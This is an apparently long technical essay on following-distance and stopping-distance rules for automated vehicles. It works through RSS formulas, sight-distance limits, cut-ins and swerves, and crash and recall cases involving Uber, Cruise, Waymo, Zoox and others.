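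Confirmation is the part of the reaction time that designers can change most easily. Suppose a car scans the road ten times a second and one scan in a thousand shows a false object in the lane. If the car brakes on a single scan, it will brake for nothing 36 times an hour. If it waits for three scans in a row, and the errors are independent, that falls to once in about 28,000 hours, but the car travels another 6 m at 30 m/s before it brakes. The errors are often not independent, since a cloud of steam that looks solid in one scan will probably look solid in the next.

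Most published values of ρ are chosen rather than measured. Hasuo treats it as the longest time the car might take to respond and keeps it the same in every traffic situation. His example of 0.3 s is an assumption, as is the 0.35 s in the UN regulation. Recorded response times depend heavily on the event. When Uber replayed the sensor data from its 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, through newer software, the software started braking less than half a second after recognising the pedestrian, according to the *Vehicle Automation Report* from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. In the crash itself, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never braked for her.

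ρ must be an upper limit on the car's response time, so the slowest responses determine it. A car that usually responds in 0.3 s but occasionally needs 1 s must use 1 s, which adds 21 m to every gap at 30 m/s.

### Objects the car has not detected

A stopping-distance rule can only check the gap to objects the car has detected, so a car that detects nothing ahead satisfies the rule at any speed. In *VLM-CASE*, for example, the controller switches off car following when it has no valid vehicle ahead, by setting a large default gap and a closing speed of zero. This is sensible if the road is empty, but not if the sensors have missed a lorry.

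Frequent rechecking does not help here, because each check uses the same list. Suppose the example car detects a stationary lorry only when it is 50 m away. The checks show no violation until that moment, and from then on the rule requires a distance of 90 m. The car hits the lorry at 22 m/s (79 km/h).

The remedy is for the software to follow the assured-clear-distance principle and treat a stretch of road as blocked until the sensors have shown that it is free, rather than ordinarily treating it as free when no object has been detected. A lidar pulse that returns from the road surface is evidence that nothing stood in its way, whereas a pulse that never returns could mean an open road, a dark object or fog.

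### Driving within sight

Let D be the distance the car has confirmed as clear. The speed limit for a fixed distance then applies with D in it, as the positive solution of ρv + v²/2a = D:

v = −aρ + √(a²ρ² + 2aD)

For D = 80 m, with a = 6 m/s² and ρ = 0.5 s, this is −3 + √(9 + 960), or about 28 m/s. The table also shows the limit for a slippery road on which the car can brake at only 3 m/s²:

| Confirmed clear distance | Braking at 6 m/s² | Braking at 3 m/s² |
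|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 12.8 m/s (46 km/h) | 9.6 m/s (35 km/h) |
| 40 m | 19.1 m/s (69 km/h) | 14.1 m/s (51 km/h) |
| 80 m | 28.1 m/s (101 km/h) | 20.5 m/s (74 km/h) |
| 180 m | 43.6 m/s (157 km/h) | 31.4 m/s (113 km/h) |

A single range figure for a car's sensors can mislead. According to the NTSB, the lidar on Uber's test car had a range of over 100 m and the radar up to 180 m. But the radar reached that far only within a 20-degree field, and its range in the wider setting was 65 m. The cameras' detection distance depended on the object's size and visibility. The D in the formula is the distance at which the car reliably detects the least visible thing it must not hit.

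On a bend, a wall or hedge limits the view. If it stands a distance m inside the car's path, and the path has radius R, the car can see roughly √(8Rm) along the road. With R = 100 m and m = 3 m, that is 49 m, which allows a speed of 21 m/s (77 km/h). On dry asphalt with μ = 0.8, cornering at 21 m/s still leaves enough grip to brake at 6 m/s². On a wet road with μ = 0.5, cornering at 21 m/s uses nearly all the grip, so the car has to drive much more slowly than the speed calculated from sight distance alone.

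The formula also assumes that whatever appears at distance D stays there. Pedestrians behind parked vehicles break this assumption, because they can enter the path far closer than the clear road suggests. Suppose a woman steps out from behind a van and needs a time t_w to reach the car's path:

1. If the car is at least its stopping distance away when she appears, it can stop.
2. If it is closer than v × t_w and keeps going, its front has passed before she reaches its path.
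3. One of the two always applies if the stopping distance is no longer than v × t_w, that is, if ρv + v²/2a ≤ v × t_w.
4. Dividing by v and rearranging gives v ≤ 2a(t_w − ρ).

If she walks at 1.5 m/s and the car passes 1.5 m from the edge of the van, she reaches the car's path in t_w = 1 s, and the limit is 6 m/s (22 km/h). Passing a metre further out raises the limit to 14 m/s (50 km/h). At the original distance, no speed is safe if the response time ρ is 1 s, or if a child runs out at 3 m/s. A pedestrian can still walk into the side of a car that respects the limit.

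One of RSS's general principles, as Hasuo gives it, is "Be cautious in areas with limited visibility". His proof for two cars in one lane does not use this principle. A designer who wants a guarantee near parked vans therefore needs assumptions about how fast people emerge, as well as about the car's own response and braking.

### Wider gaps when perception is poor

Some designs lengthen the required gap as the car's view gets worse. *VLM-CASE*, published in July 2026, uses a vision-language model, a system trained on images and text, to label the scene in the front camera's picture. The software turns the labels for weather, time of day and, at night, street lighting into a score o between 0 (nothing reliably visible) and 1 (perfect visibility). It then adds an observability margin to the RSS distance:

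(d₀ + t₀v) × (1 − o)^α

Here d₀ is a fixed distance, t₀ is a time in seconds, and α is an exponent between 0 and 1. In perfect visibility the margin is zero.

According to the paper, the exponent makes a moderate loss of visibility add little to the gap and a severe loss add nearly the full buffer. But an exponent below 1 makes even a moderate loss add a large part of the buffer. If the full buffer is 35 m and α = 0.5, losing a quarter of visibility (o = 0.75) adds 17.5 m, half the buffer. The simulated gaps fit the formula better than the explanation. The car's average gap was 24.0 m by day, 38.7 m on a clear night with strong street lighting (o = 0.83), and 47.6 m on a clear night without lighting. This makes the car more cautious, but it also keeps long gaps on well-lit roads.

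The tests took place in CARLA, a driving simulator. In the hardest group, the car ahead braked to a stop on a dry road by day, on a wet road in heavy rain at night, and on snow on a clear night. The full system completed all 54 runs, while the same controller with its grip and visibility values fixed for good conditions completed 82%. Most of that difference came from adjusting to the road's grip. The rainy night tested visibility, and there the fixed version already completed 17 of 18 runs. It failed the other run because the car lost its heading, not because it hit the car ahead, and adding the visibility adjustment alone prevented that failure. The visibility adjustment also made the stops gentler. The shortest time to collision averaged 4.6 s with that adjustment alone and 2.9 s with the grip adjustment alone.

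These results provide little evidence about the failures that poor visibility causes most directly, in which the car detects the vehicle ahead late or not at all. The margin lengthens the gap behind a detected vehicle, but it has no effect when the car detects none, because car following is then switched off. A car in fog would therefore also need the speed limit from the previous section.

The labels may also be out of date. The model analyses a picture every 2 s and takes 1.18 s to do so, so the controller may be using labels from a picture up to 3.18 s old. At 30 m/s the car travels 95 m in that time. After extra training the model got all the labels right for 98.3% of test images, but those images came from the same simulator as the training images. The weather labels cover only clear air, heavy rain and dense fog, not smoke, dust or glare.

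Saad Saoud and Ayyash (2026), in *Integrity-Gated Eco-CACC*, convert uncertainty about the car's position into a distance. Their car approaches a traffic light on an energy-saving speed plan and calculates a trust score from how well its sensor readings match its expectations. A score of s corresponds to a possible position error of 15 m × ln(1/s), which is zero at full trust and 12 m at s = 0.45. The car may continue with its plan only if the distance to the stop line is at least its stopping distance plus this possible error. Otherwise it brakes at 2.5 m/s².

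For simplicity, the simulated car uses a fixed threshold of 0.45, which is sufficient only when the car has at least 12 m to spare. At s = 0.5, the possible error is 10.4 m, so a car with only 5 m to spare should brake according to the formula, but the fixed threshold lets it continue.

In seven simulated approaches, the car drove through in the normal case and when its satellite positioning was noisy or missing. It stopped 15 to 50 m short of the line when the signal timing was wrong, the vehicle ahead braked, an emergency vehicle had priority or the sensors disagreed. Saad Saoud and Ayyash designed these scenarios to test the logic, without realistic sensor noise. The proof assumes that the score never understates the true error, but two sensors that agree on the same wrong position would produce high trust and no extra distance.

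### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's own driving software, with a human operator at the wheel to supervise. The road was dry and the car was travelling at about 20 m/s (45 mph). The *Vehicle Automation Report* and the NTSB's final accident report reconstruct the last seconds from the car's data. The 74 m distance below comes from the NTSB, and the other distances are estimates from the recorded speeds.

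| Time before impact | Distance | Software's label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 110 m | vehicle | not on the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 100 m | unknown object | standing still |
| 3.9 s | 74 m | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | 50 m | bicycle | standing still |
| 1.5 s | 28 m | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | bicycle | in the car's lane |

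The sensors detected the woman in good time. From 20 m/s, the example values for braking and response give a stopping distance of 43 m, so the car could still have stopped in time if it had begun to respond when she was 50 m away. The tracking failed because the software discarded the record of her earlier positions each time it changed its label for her, so it could not calculate her speed and treated her as stationary. When a "vehicle" or "bicycle" label lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do. Neither prediction had her crossing into the car's path. The software could predict such a crossing only for someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

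The software recognised the danger 1.2 s before impact and started its emergency procedure. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took control. Uber added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began.

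If the danger remained after that second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Braking within the limits could hardly ever prevent a collision with a stationary obstacle straight ahead, because an emergency by definition meant that such braking was already not enough, and one second later the car was about 20 m closer. The collision could become avoidable again only if the hazard had moved away or the software had misjudged the situation at first.

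Stopping within 22 m would have required braking at 8.5 m/s² or more. The Tempe police calculated that the car could average 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², on that road, but even a short delay would have made it impossible to stop in time. Braking at 7 m/s² from that instant would still have cut the impact speed from 17 m/s to about 8 m/s. The software's second limit, which let braking increase by only 5 m/s² per second, would have prevented most of this reduction. Braking would have taken 1.4 s to reach 7 m/s², and the car would have hit her at about 15 m/s.

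The operator had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television programme, and took the wheel 0.02 s before the impact. Volvo's own emergency braking was off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands from two systems.

Premise 4 of the safety argument failed first, because the software did not have the woman's speed. Premise 3 failed when the software suppressed braking for one second. Premise 2 failed because of a design decision, although the brakes were sound. The standard formula also covers only objects directly ahead, and she entered the lane from the side.

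Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, removed the one-second delay, raised the limit on how quickly braking can increase to 20 m/s³, and allowed braking that could only make a crash less severe. In Uber's replay of the crash data, the revised software recognised the pedestrian about 88 m away and began to brake more than 4 s before the original impact. Braking at about 2.5 m/s² from that point would have been enough to avoid the crash. The replay shows that the changes address this crash, but it is weaker evidence that they would handle a different unusual one, because Uber already knew what had gone wrong. Uber told investigators that hard braking for false alarms had not increased in tests at up to 25 mph.

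### A bus and a towed pickup

In the next two cases the vehicle ahead was in plain view. On 23 March 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, ran into the back of a San Francisco bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the form in which a manufacturer notifies NHTSA of a defect, the car saw both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. The software assumed that the front section was still moving forward and would pull the rear section with it, even as the bus slowed, so the car braked too late.

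A braking-leader rule allows for a bus that slows down, so premise 1 would have held under that rule. Premise 4 failed because the software's estimate of the bus's motion was wrong, and premise 3 failed because the car braked late. A check that used only the measured distance and speed of the bus's rear end would not have depended on a prediction about its front. Cruise updated the software two days after the crash and later recalled it on all 300 affected driving systems.

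On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The truck was driving in the central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right. A driverless Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have predicted the pickup's motion wrongly because the pickup stayed at an angle to the truck and did not follow in its track. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

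Premise 4 failed here as well, and premise 5 became doubtful, because the formula applies only to a definite vehicle in the same lane and this one was partly in two. The two cars ran the same software and made the same mistake within minutes, so an estimate of risk from a fleet's record cannot treat their errors as independent. Waymo finished updating its cars in January 2024 and filed the recall, covering 444 of them, in February.

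### Recalls and investigations since then

The closest recent parallel is Tesla's FSD, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation, covering an estimated 2.4 million vehicles, into whether the system detects when its cameras can no longer see properly and warns the driver. The agency has since upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which includes nine crashes, one of them fatal. Just Auto quotes NHTSA as saying that in several of the crashes the system "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle". In those cases premise 4 failed completely, so no value of a or ρ would have made the system keep a safe gap. NHTSA's request for information from Tesla lists glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common causes of reduced visibility. Tesla's analysis found that a later software update might have affected three of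 the nine crashes.

In May 2026 NHTSA began investigating Avride, whose automated cars had crashed in Dallas and Austin. The agency is examining how the cars change lanes and how they respond to vehicles in or entering the lane ahead and to stationary objects partly blocking it. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), filed in August, covers 223 vehicles. It addresses only unsafe sideways manoeuvres, not how the cars respond to vehicles or objects in the lane ahead. Avride's cars still carry a human operator.

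Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes an empty driverless taxi that, with no vehicle ahead to follow, drove into heavy smoke in June. The smoke hid a fire scene that the emergency services had not marked with cones. The taxi braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped without injuring anyone. The recall covers 105 vehicles whose software may not detect heavy smoke. If smoke cuts the confirmed clear distance to 10 m, the sight formula limits the example car to 8.4 m/s (30 km/h), but the car can follow this limit only if its software recognises that the smoke has shortened its view.

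Two Waymo recalls from 2026 concern hazards other than objects standing in the lane. One covers software that may let a car slow down and then drive into standing water, with 3,791 potentially affected units (NHTSA, 2026). In the other, according to NHTSA, the car may enter a closed construction zone on a freeway. In the water case, the brakes and the response may both have been adequate, since the car slowed down. A stopping-distance rule would have kept it out of the water only if the software had treated the water's edge as an obstacle and measured the distance to it.

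## Cut-ins, cut-outs and the traffic behind

The proof behind the braking-leader rule assumes two cars in one lane with a safe gap between them at the start. Another driver can break either assumption in about a second by moving into or out of the lane. The rule also ignores the car behind, which may not be able to stop as quickly as the self-driving car.

### A car moves into the gap

Suppose a self-driving car follows another car at 30 m/s with the required gap of 33.75 m. A third car, also doing 30 m/s, changes lanes into the gap, 20 m ahead of the self-driving car. If the third car then brakes at 8 m/s², the self-driving car hits it after 3.3 s at a closing speed of 9.6 m/s (35 km/h), even though it responds in 0.5 s and brakes at its full 6 m/s².

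Keeping a longer gap before a cut-in gives limited protection. If a 4.5 m long car moves into the exact middle of the gap, the self-driving car needs a gap of 72 m at the start to have 33.75 m left. The other driver may move in closer than that, and a longer gap leaves room for more drivers to cut in.

If the car that cut in keeps its speed, the own car can restore a safe gap quickly, because the required gap falls steeply as the own car slows. Full braking restores it in 0.4 s, when the own car has slowed to 27.5 m/s. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes 1.2 s. Including the response time, the own car is vulnerable to a sudden stop by the other car for 0.9 s with full braking and 1.7 s with gentle braking. Until the gap is safe again, the induction that supports RSS does not guarantee safety.

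For cut-ins, RSS uses a second safe distance, measured sideways. *Safe Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Driving*, by De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo, describes the calculation. It assumes that both cars accelerate sideways towards each other as hard as the model allows during the response time, and that each then brakes its sideways movement at a set minimum rate. A small space must remain between them. With a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², sideways braking of 2 m/s², a response time of 0.1 s and a remaining space of 0.1 m, two cars driving straight need 0.22 m between them.

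With the 0.5 s response time of the running example, the same formula gives 3.1 m. Two cars 1.8 m wide, each in the middle of a 3.7 m lane, are only 1.9 m apart, so under this formula they could never safely drive side by side. A designer using a 0.5 s response time therefore has to assume that other drivers move sideways more gently. If the assumed limit on sideways acceleration is 1 m/s², the required distance is about 0.5 m, but a driver who swerves harder than that breaks the assumption.

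In RSS, two cars are in danger only when the gap along the road and the distance sideways are both too short. What they must do depends on which of the two became too short last:

- If it was the gap along the road, the car behind has to brake.
- If it was the sideways distance, both cars have to stop moving towards each other.

When a driver cuts in from the next lane with too little room, the sideways distance is the last to become unsafe. The self-driving car is driving straight and already complies, so the driver who moves across breaks the rule. Under RSS, the self-driving car must still avoid hitting the other car if it can do so without causing another crash.

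De Iaco and colleagues explain that the duties are divided this way because a car that treats every other vehicle as an adversary becomes so cautious that it makes little progress. For example, a car alongside a lorry has no gap along the road, so it could never pass if it had to be safe against any sudden swerve by the lorry. Assigning responsibility solves that problem, but it does not shorten anyone's braking distance. UN Regulation No. 157 makes a similar compromise by requiring the system to avoid collisions only in cut-ins that leave it a minimum time to collision.

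### The leader swerves away

In a cut-out, the leader leaves the lane and exposes whatever was in front of it. Suppose a self-driving car follows at 30 m/s with the 33.75 m gap that the braking-leader rule requires, and the leader's driver notices a stopped car very late and steers around it. The stopped car is then 40 m ahead, but the self-driving car needs 90 m to stop. It covers 15 m before it starts to brake and has 25 m left, so it hits the stopped car at 24.5 m/s (88 km/h).

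The rule fails in a cut-out because it subtracts the leader's braking distance from the required gap, which is justified only while the leader stays in the lane. Because the leader drives over the lane first, its path is also good evidence that the lane is clear, but only up to the point where it steers away.

To be safe against the latest possible cut-out, the self-driving car needs a gap of almost its full stopping distance, which is 90 m here. If the leader is 4.5 m long and clears the lane just as it reaches a stopped car, the self-driving car has its gap plus 4.5 m in which to stop, so it needs a gap of 85.5 m. With a two-second gap of 60 m, it would hit the stopped car at 17.5 m/s (63 km/h).

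The leader's movement gives some warning. If it accelerates sideways at 5 m/s², it takes about 0.9 s to move 2 m, and in that time the own car covers 27 m. If the own car responded when the movement began, it would have 67 m instead of 40 m, and its impact speed would fall from 24.5 to about 17 m/s. But it would also brake whenever a leader changed lanes. Sensors that can detect objects past or over the leader are a better solution, though they work better behind a low car than behind a lorry.

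Stationary vehicles on fast roads are a hazard. The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes that happened in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle at highway speed. Both cars were in a hands-free mode that a driver has to supervise.

### What hard braking does to the car behind

Suppose a human driver follows a self-driving car at 30 m/s with a gap of 30 m, or one second, and takes 1.5 s to start braking. The self-driving car brakes at 6 m/s² for an obstacle. The driver behind also brakes at 6 m/s², but hits the self-driving car after 4.1 s at a closing speed of 9 m/s (32 km/h). If the self-driving car had braked at 3 m/s² instead, the gap behind it would have shrunk by less than 7 m.

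The self-driving car can brake gently only if it starts early. If it waits until the obstacle is 90 m away, which is its stopping distance, it has to brake as hard as it can. If it begins to respond at 165 m, braking at 3 m/s² is enough. According to De Iaco and colleagues, tailgaters are one reason why RSS uses a comfortable braking rate in its formula, even though this requires a longer gap ahead.

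Under RSS, the tailgater would be at fault for the collision in this example. That is harder to accept when the self-driving car brakes for an obstacle that does not exist. A stopping-distance rule prohibits too short a gap but not an unnecessary stop, so a designer who judges the software only by how often it breaks the rule would have no reason to reduce false alarms.

### How often other drivers hit self-driving cars

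Rear-end collisions are the most common type of crash that companies report for self-driving cars. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, a presentation of NHTSA data, classified 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. Among cars and other light vehicles, 446 crashes (31%) were rear-end collisions, and in 97% of those the self-driving car was the one struck. Wiacek also recorded what the struck car was doing just before the impact, if the software was driving:

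| Movement before impact | No safety driver | Safety driver on board |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 78% | 68% |
| Moving at a lower constant speed | 13% | 15% |
| Slowing down | 9% | 17% |

Braking appears to be a factor in only a small share of these crashes, but the figures probably understate it because a car that made an emergency stop a second earlier is counted as stopped, just like one that has waited a minute at a red light. The data also have no comparison group. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contact, whereas human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's press release *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

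The institute's own study does have a comparison group. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles that people drove in the same cities and years, leaving out freeways. To make the crashes comparable, they read the company reports and kept those that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. For rear-end crashes between two vehicles, the rates per million miles were:

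| | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 0.04 (2 crashes) | 0.43 | −91% |
| Was hit from behind | 0.26 (13 crashes) | 0.43 | −40% |

The 40% reduction is based on only 13 crashes. The 95% confidence interval runs from 65% fewer to 3% more, so the true rate could be the same as for human drivers. The choice of which crashes to keep is also subjective, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge.

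In this study, being hit from behind made up 20% of Waymo's crashes and 11% of the human drivers', although Waymo's cars were hit from behind less often per mile. Waymo's share is higher because its cars have so few crashes of other kinds. A high share of rear-end crashes therefore cannot show that self-driving cars are hit unusually often.

More recent data suggest that the true reduction may be small. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo's safety data page lists 88 rear-end crashes with injuries over that distance, 48% fewer than the 169 it would expect of human drivers. The reduction for injury crashes of all types is 82%.

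The 169 expected crashes include both drivers who hit someone and drivers who were hit. A two-car collision has one of each, so about 85 of the 169 would be drivers who were hit. If Waymo's cars were the ones struck in 13 out of every 15 cases, as in the study by Teoh and colleagues, they were hit about 76 times. That is only a tenth lower, so most of Waymo's advantage in rear-end crashes would come from rarely hitting anyone else. The estimate is rough, partly because Waymo raises the human figure to allow for injury crashes not reported to the police. Still, neither data set gives good evidence that other drivers hit Waymo's cars more often than they hit each other.

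### What happened before the impact

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in a newsletter about AI, gives more detail about the circumstances. One of its two writers read Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was injured or an airbag deployed. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind:

- 24 happened while the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light;
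- 13 happened while it was moving;
- 6 happened while it was giving way to a pedestrian or another vehicle;
- 4 happened after it had stopped to let a passenger in or out;
- in one, a speeding car hit a line of stopped cars.

In most of these cases, the driver behind would also have had to stop if a human had been driving the car in front. A few are less clear. In Phoenix, a Waymo braked and changed lanes when a dog ran into the road, and another vehicle hit it from behind. In another crash, a Waymo in a queue set off when the light turned green and then stopped again. Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* gives the reason as "the detection of a potential nearby emergency vehicle". A pickup truck waiting behind the Waymo drove into its rear, and the Waymo's passenger reported a minor injury.

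These accounts come from the companies, which rarely state how hard the car braked, so we cannot tell how many of the 13 moving Waymos had slowed abruptly.

The clearest case of a braking problem involves Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after two motorcyclists ran into the backs of Zoox vehicles that had braked suddenly (The Washington Times, 2024). Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 to correct the way they braked, and NHTSA later closed the investigation, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026).

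### Injuries without a collision

Sudden braking can hurt people even if nothing hits the car. In August and September 2026, several outlets covered a TechCrunch review of injury reports filed with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator. The reports concern people employed to supervise the software in Waymo and Zoox test cars. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* gives a total of at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains.

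Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, describes some of the cases. Transdev, the contractor that employs Waymo's test drivers, reported 11 injuries for 2025, mostly from hard braking. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after the car braked for an unexplained reason. In at least two other incidents, the car braked hard without an apparent cause. Zoox drivers described repeated abrupt stops, some of them for debris that was not there. Some stops happened because the system had shut itself down after an internal fault.

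Both companies pointed to the distances their test fleets cover, which Waymo put at tens of millions of miles and Zoox at millions. Zoox added that hard braking is sometimes necessary. The reports and replies do not contain enough information to compare the fleets with professional drivers, or to tell how many of the stops prevented a crash. They do show that a false alarm can cause harm even on an empty road. A designer who lengthens ρ so that the car can confirm an obstacle over several scans gives up part of the gap ahead to reduce injuries of this kind.

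### Steering instead of braking

At higher speeds, a car can often get around an obstacle in less distance than it needs to stop. Suppose it has to move 2 m sideways and can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s²:

1. The sideways movement takes √(2 × 2/5) = 0.89 s.
2. In that time the car travels 0.89v along the road.
3. Braking to a stop at 6 m/s² takes v²/12.
4. The two distances are equal at v = 12 × 0.89, or about 11 m/s (39 km/h).

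Above that speed, swerving takes less road than braking. At 30 m/s, swerving takes 27 m and braking takes 75 m. In the cut-out described above, only 25 m remained after the response time, so a swerving car would have moved only 1.7 m sideways and clipped the stopped car. It would have passed if the gap at the start had been 42 m instead of 40 m.

The calculation covers only the first half of the manoeuvre. After moving 2 m sideways, the car is still drifting at 4.5 m/s, and it needs another 0.89 s and 2 m to straighten up. It ends up 4 m to the side of where it started, slightly more than the width of a lane. If only 2 m is available, such as on a hard shoulder, the car has to begin steering back halfway. The swerve then takes 1.26 s and beats braking only above 15 m/s (55 km/h).

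The swerve also needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.51, which a wet road may not provide. However, low grip affects swerving less than braking. Halving the sideways acceleration lengthens the swerve by 41%, while halving the deceleration doubles the braking distance.

De Iaco and colleagues add swerving to RSS as a permitted response. The original model treats each car as a point that can accelerate sideways independently. They use a *bicycle model*, with one front wheel and one rear wheel, in which the car has to turn to move sideways. The car swerves without braking along two equal arcs, first towards the next lane and then back to straight. The required gap is the distance the car covers before it is clear of the leader, minus the distance the leader covers in that time while braking at its limit. The formula also allows for the length of both vehicles and the extra width of a car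 at an angle.

Above 8 m/s, their swerves needed less distance than braking. At 20 m/s, the required gap was 65% to 79% shorter than with braking, depending on the leader's speed. The savings are large because the comparison uses comfortable braking of at most 2 m/s², which takes 100 m to stop from 20 m/s. By a rough calculation, their swerve takes about 31 m at that speed, and an emergency stop at 6 m/s² takes 33 m. A gentle swerve therefore saves little distance over hard braking at 20 m/s, though it is easier on the passengers and the driver behind.

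They also calculate the gap that the self-driving car needs if the leader is the one that swerves. They conclude that this gap is smaller than the one needed behind a braking leader, because the swerving leader is leaving the lane. This is correct for the leader, but the calculation leaves out the obstacle that made it swerve.

Swerving works only if a lane or shoulder is free. The proof assumes that a car never brakes and swerves at the same time, and never turns back once it has committed to the other lane. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki, 2020) extends the method to a following distance that is safe if every vehicle keeps it. The swerving car must also keep safe distances from the vehicles in the lane it enters.

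Those distances can be long. Suppose the own car swerves at 30 m/s into a lane where another car is coming up from behind at 35 m/s. If that driver takes 1.5 s to respond and brakes at 6 m/s², the braking-leader rule requires 98 m between the two cars. The own car also needs 33.75 m to a vehicle ahead travelling at its own speed. Including the own car's length, about 136 m of the next lane must be free. If it is not, the own car has cut in on someone else, and under RSS it is responsible for the unsafe gap.

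A car that follows more closely because it could swerve needs the next lane to stay free the whole time. As soon as another vehicle pulls alongside, the gap ahead is too short, even though nothing in the car's own lane has changed. Shorter gaps would be most useful in dense traffic, where the next lane is least likely to be free.

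## How much caution is reasonable

A gap of 90 m protects the example car even if the car ahead stops instantly, but following distance can't protect it from a driver who swerves into its side. A stopping-distance rule must therefore specify which actions by other drivers the car has to be ready for. That choice determines how far apart cars drive and who gets hurt when a driver does something the rule doesn't cover.

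### The duty of care

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from the strictest standard, which they call absolute safety. An action is absolutely safe if no accident can follow from it. In their example, a car on a motorway is surrounded by other cars, and one of them could hit it whatever it does. A designer could rule this out only by keeping the car off every multi-lane road, which they say "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

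Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) bases its standard of caution on the *duty of care* from tort law, the law on compensation for harm. This duty obliges people to take reasonable care when they do things that could hurt others. What counts as reasonable shifts with social norms, and courts settle it gradually by ruling on past accidents. Human drivers already rely on such a standard when they allow for the car ahead braking suddenly, but not for every conceivable thing it could do, because then they could not drive at all. RSS expresses these expectations as numbers.

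Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a reading of the duty of care that matches how people understand the law, leaves the car agile enough to drive, and lets an engineer prove that the software obeys it. They reject a rule that would let a car change lanes only when no other driver has to adjust in any way. They consider it over-cautious for most societies, since the car would block traffic.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" puts the risk of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving, and assumes that society will demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines. Showing that rate by driving alone would take about 30 billion miles, and the count would start again after every change to the planning software, which is why the paper offers a formal proof. The proof is narrower than the target because it covers only accidents that the self-driving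 car causes.

The guarantee also depends on the values in the formula. Choosing a value for a_L means deciding how hard a driver may expect the car in front to brake, which is why Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values and to start discussing them early. The values can differ between human drivers and computers, since a computer usually responds faster and can brake more effectively, and wet or icy roads may need their own values.

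A shared assumption about how hard the car ahead might brake also keeps more careful companies from being at a disadvantage. If a company assumes gentler braking, its cars can follow more closely and make better progress, but the people in the car ahead bear part of the risk.

### Not at fault, or no collision

Suppose a regulator sets a_L at 8 m/s², and the driver ahead of the example car brakes at 1 g because a child runs into the road. The example car, at its required gap, hits the leader at 11 m/s, and under RSS it is not responsible for the crash. The driver in front did nothing wrong either, since anyone would want a driver to brake as hard as possible for a child.

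If the regulator had set a_L to 9.81 m/s², the required gap would have been 44 m and the cars would not have touched. The choice of a_L therefore determines whether this crash counts as a failure of the self-driving car, though the classification makes no difference to the people in the two cars. A promise that the car will not be at fault is weaker than a promise that it will not collide, and how much weaker depends on the value the regulator chooses.

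The parking-lot argument is only a partial answer to this objection. It is convincing for collisions from the side or from behind, which the car often cannot prevent. It fails for the car ahead, because a 90 m gap is enough even if that car stops instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that gap because traffic could not flow normally with it. Their case for 33.75 m over 90 m therefore rests on how much traffic a road would lose, which can be calculated.

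RSS requires a car not only to avoid blame but also to avoid any accident it can without causing another. But that second duty applies once something is already going wrong, when it is too late for the car to add the ten metres of distance it did not keep.

### What a longer gap costs

On a lane full of identical cars at the same speed, each car takes up its own length plus the gap in front of it. The number of cars passing a point per second is therefore

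flow = v/(d + car length)

With cars 5 m long at 30 m/s and a gap of 33.75 m, one car passes every 1.29 s, which makes about 2,800 an hour. Longer gaps reduce the flow quickly:

| Gap at 30 m/s | Cars per hour and lane |
|---|---|
| 33.75 m (leader brakes at up to 8 m/s²) | 2,790 |
| 44 m (leader brakes at up to 1 g) | 2,200 |
| 60 m (two seconds) | 1,660 |
| 90 m (leader may stop dead) | 1,140 |

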